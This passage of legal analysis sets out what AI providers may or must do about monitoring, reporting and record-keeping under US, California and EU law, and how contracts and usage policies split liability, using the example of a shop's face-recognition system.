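American law gives providers considerable freedom to monitor users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that companies can do so with users' consent or to protect their own property, although lawyers often question whether a privacy policy establishes consent. Companies can also alert the police if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. They had no clear duty to do so when de Mello Barreto wrote in March 2025.

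Supporters of mandatory reporting want to stop banned users from moving to another provider. They can point to the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to search for it. This distinction has helped the law survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. One appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". But a company that must report only what it discovers has a reason not to look, much as European hosts do. It could also encrypt conversations or run models on users' own devices, leaving it nothing to inspect.

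California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical incidents but not ordinary misuse such as fraud.

Mandatory record-keeping would be harder to avoid. Since 1970, American banks have had to keep records of customers and transactions, and to report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But chatbot conversations can reveal far more than bank transfers, and the court has since strengthened protection for some digital records, such as phone locations, so a law requiring providers to keep every conversation might be unconstitutional. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting automated scans to signs of catastrophic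 misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and deleting the records after a fixed period unless a court orders otherwise.

### What contracts and usage policies can do

A contract can require the shop to obtain consent and to repay any money the provider loses through the shop's misconduct. It can also allow the provider to ask questions or suspend the account. These terms let the provider respond before a regulator gets involved.

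But the shop's visitors haven't signed the contract, so it can't take away their rights. Under the GDPR, a person who suffers damage can claim the full amount from any company responsible for it, and that company can then recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards visitors €100,000, and the shop is 80% responsible and the provider 20%. If the shop goes bankrupt, the provider may have to pay the whole sum, and its contractual right to recover €80,000 from the shop may be worth very little.

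The legal effect of a usage policy depends on the rule in question. Once Article 25 applies, a provider that has clearly told customers not to use its system for high-risk purposes doesn't have to help those who do. A similar statement probably won't count as an adequate safeguard under the ban on systems that make intimate images, because it doesn't stop anyone from making such images.

Small customers usually have to accept the provider's terms as written, and Cobbe and Singh see this imbalance of power as a problem for the usual division of legal responsibility. Before paying anyone to build an unusual project, a customer should ask the provider in writing whether the terms allow it and find out what documentation is available.

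A provider can also make its policy harder to overlook. When a customer first creates a collection of faces, the service could display the rules on identifying people and ask what the collection is for. The shop's owner, who may never have read the full terms, might then learn that the plan needs every visitor's consent. If the owner truthfully answers "to recognise people as they come in", the provider will know about a use that is probably illegal. It therefore needs staff who will read the answer and are willing to refuse the customer.
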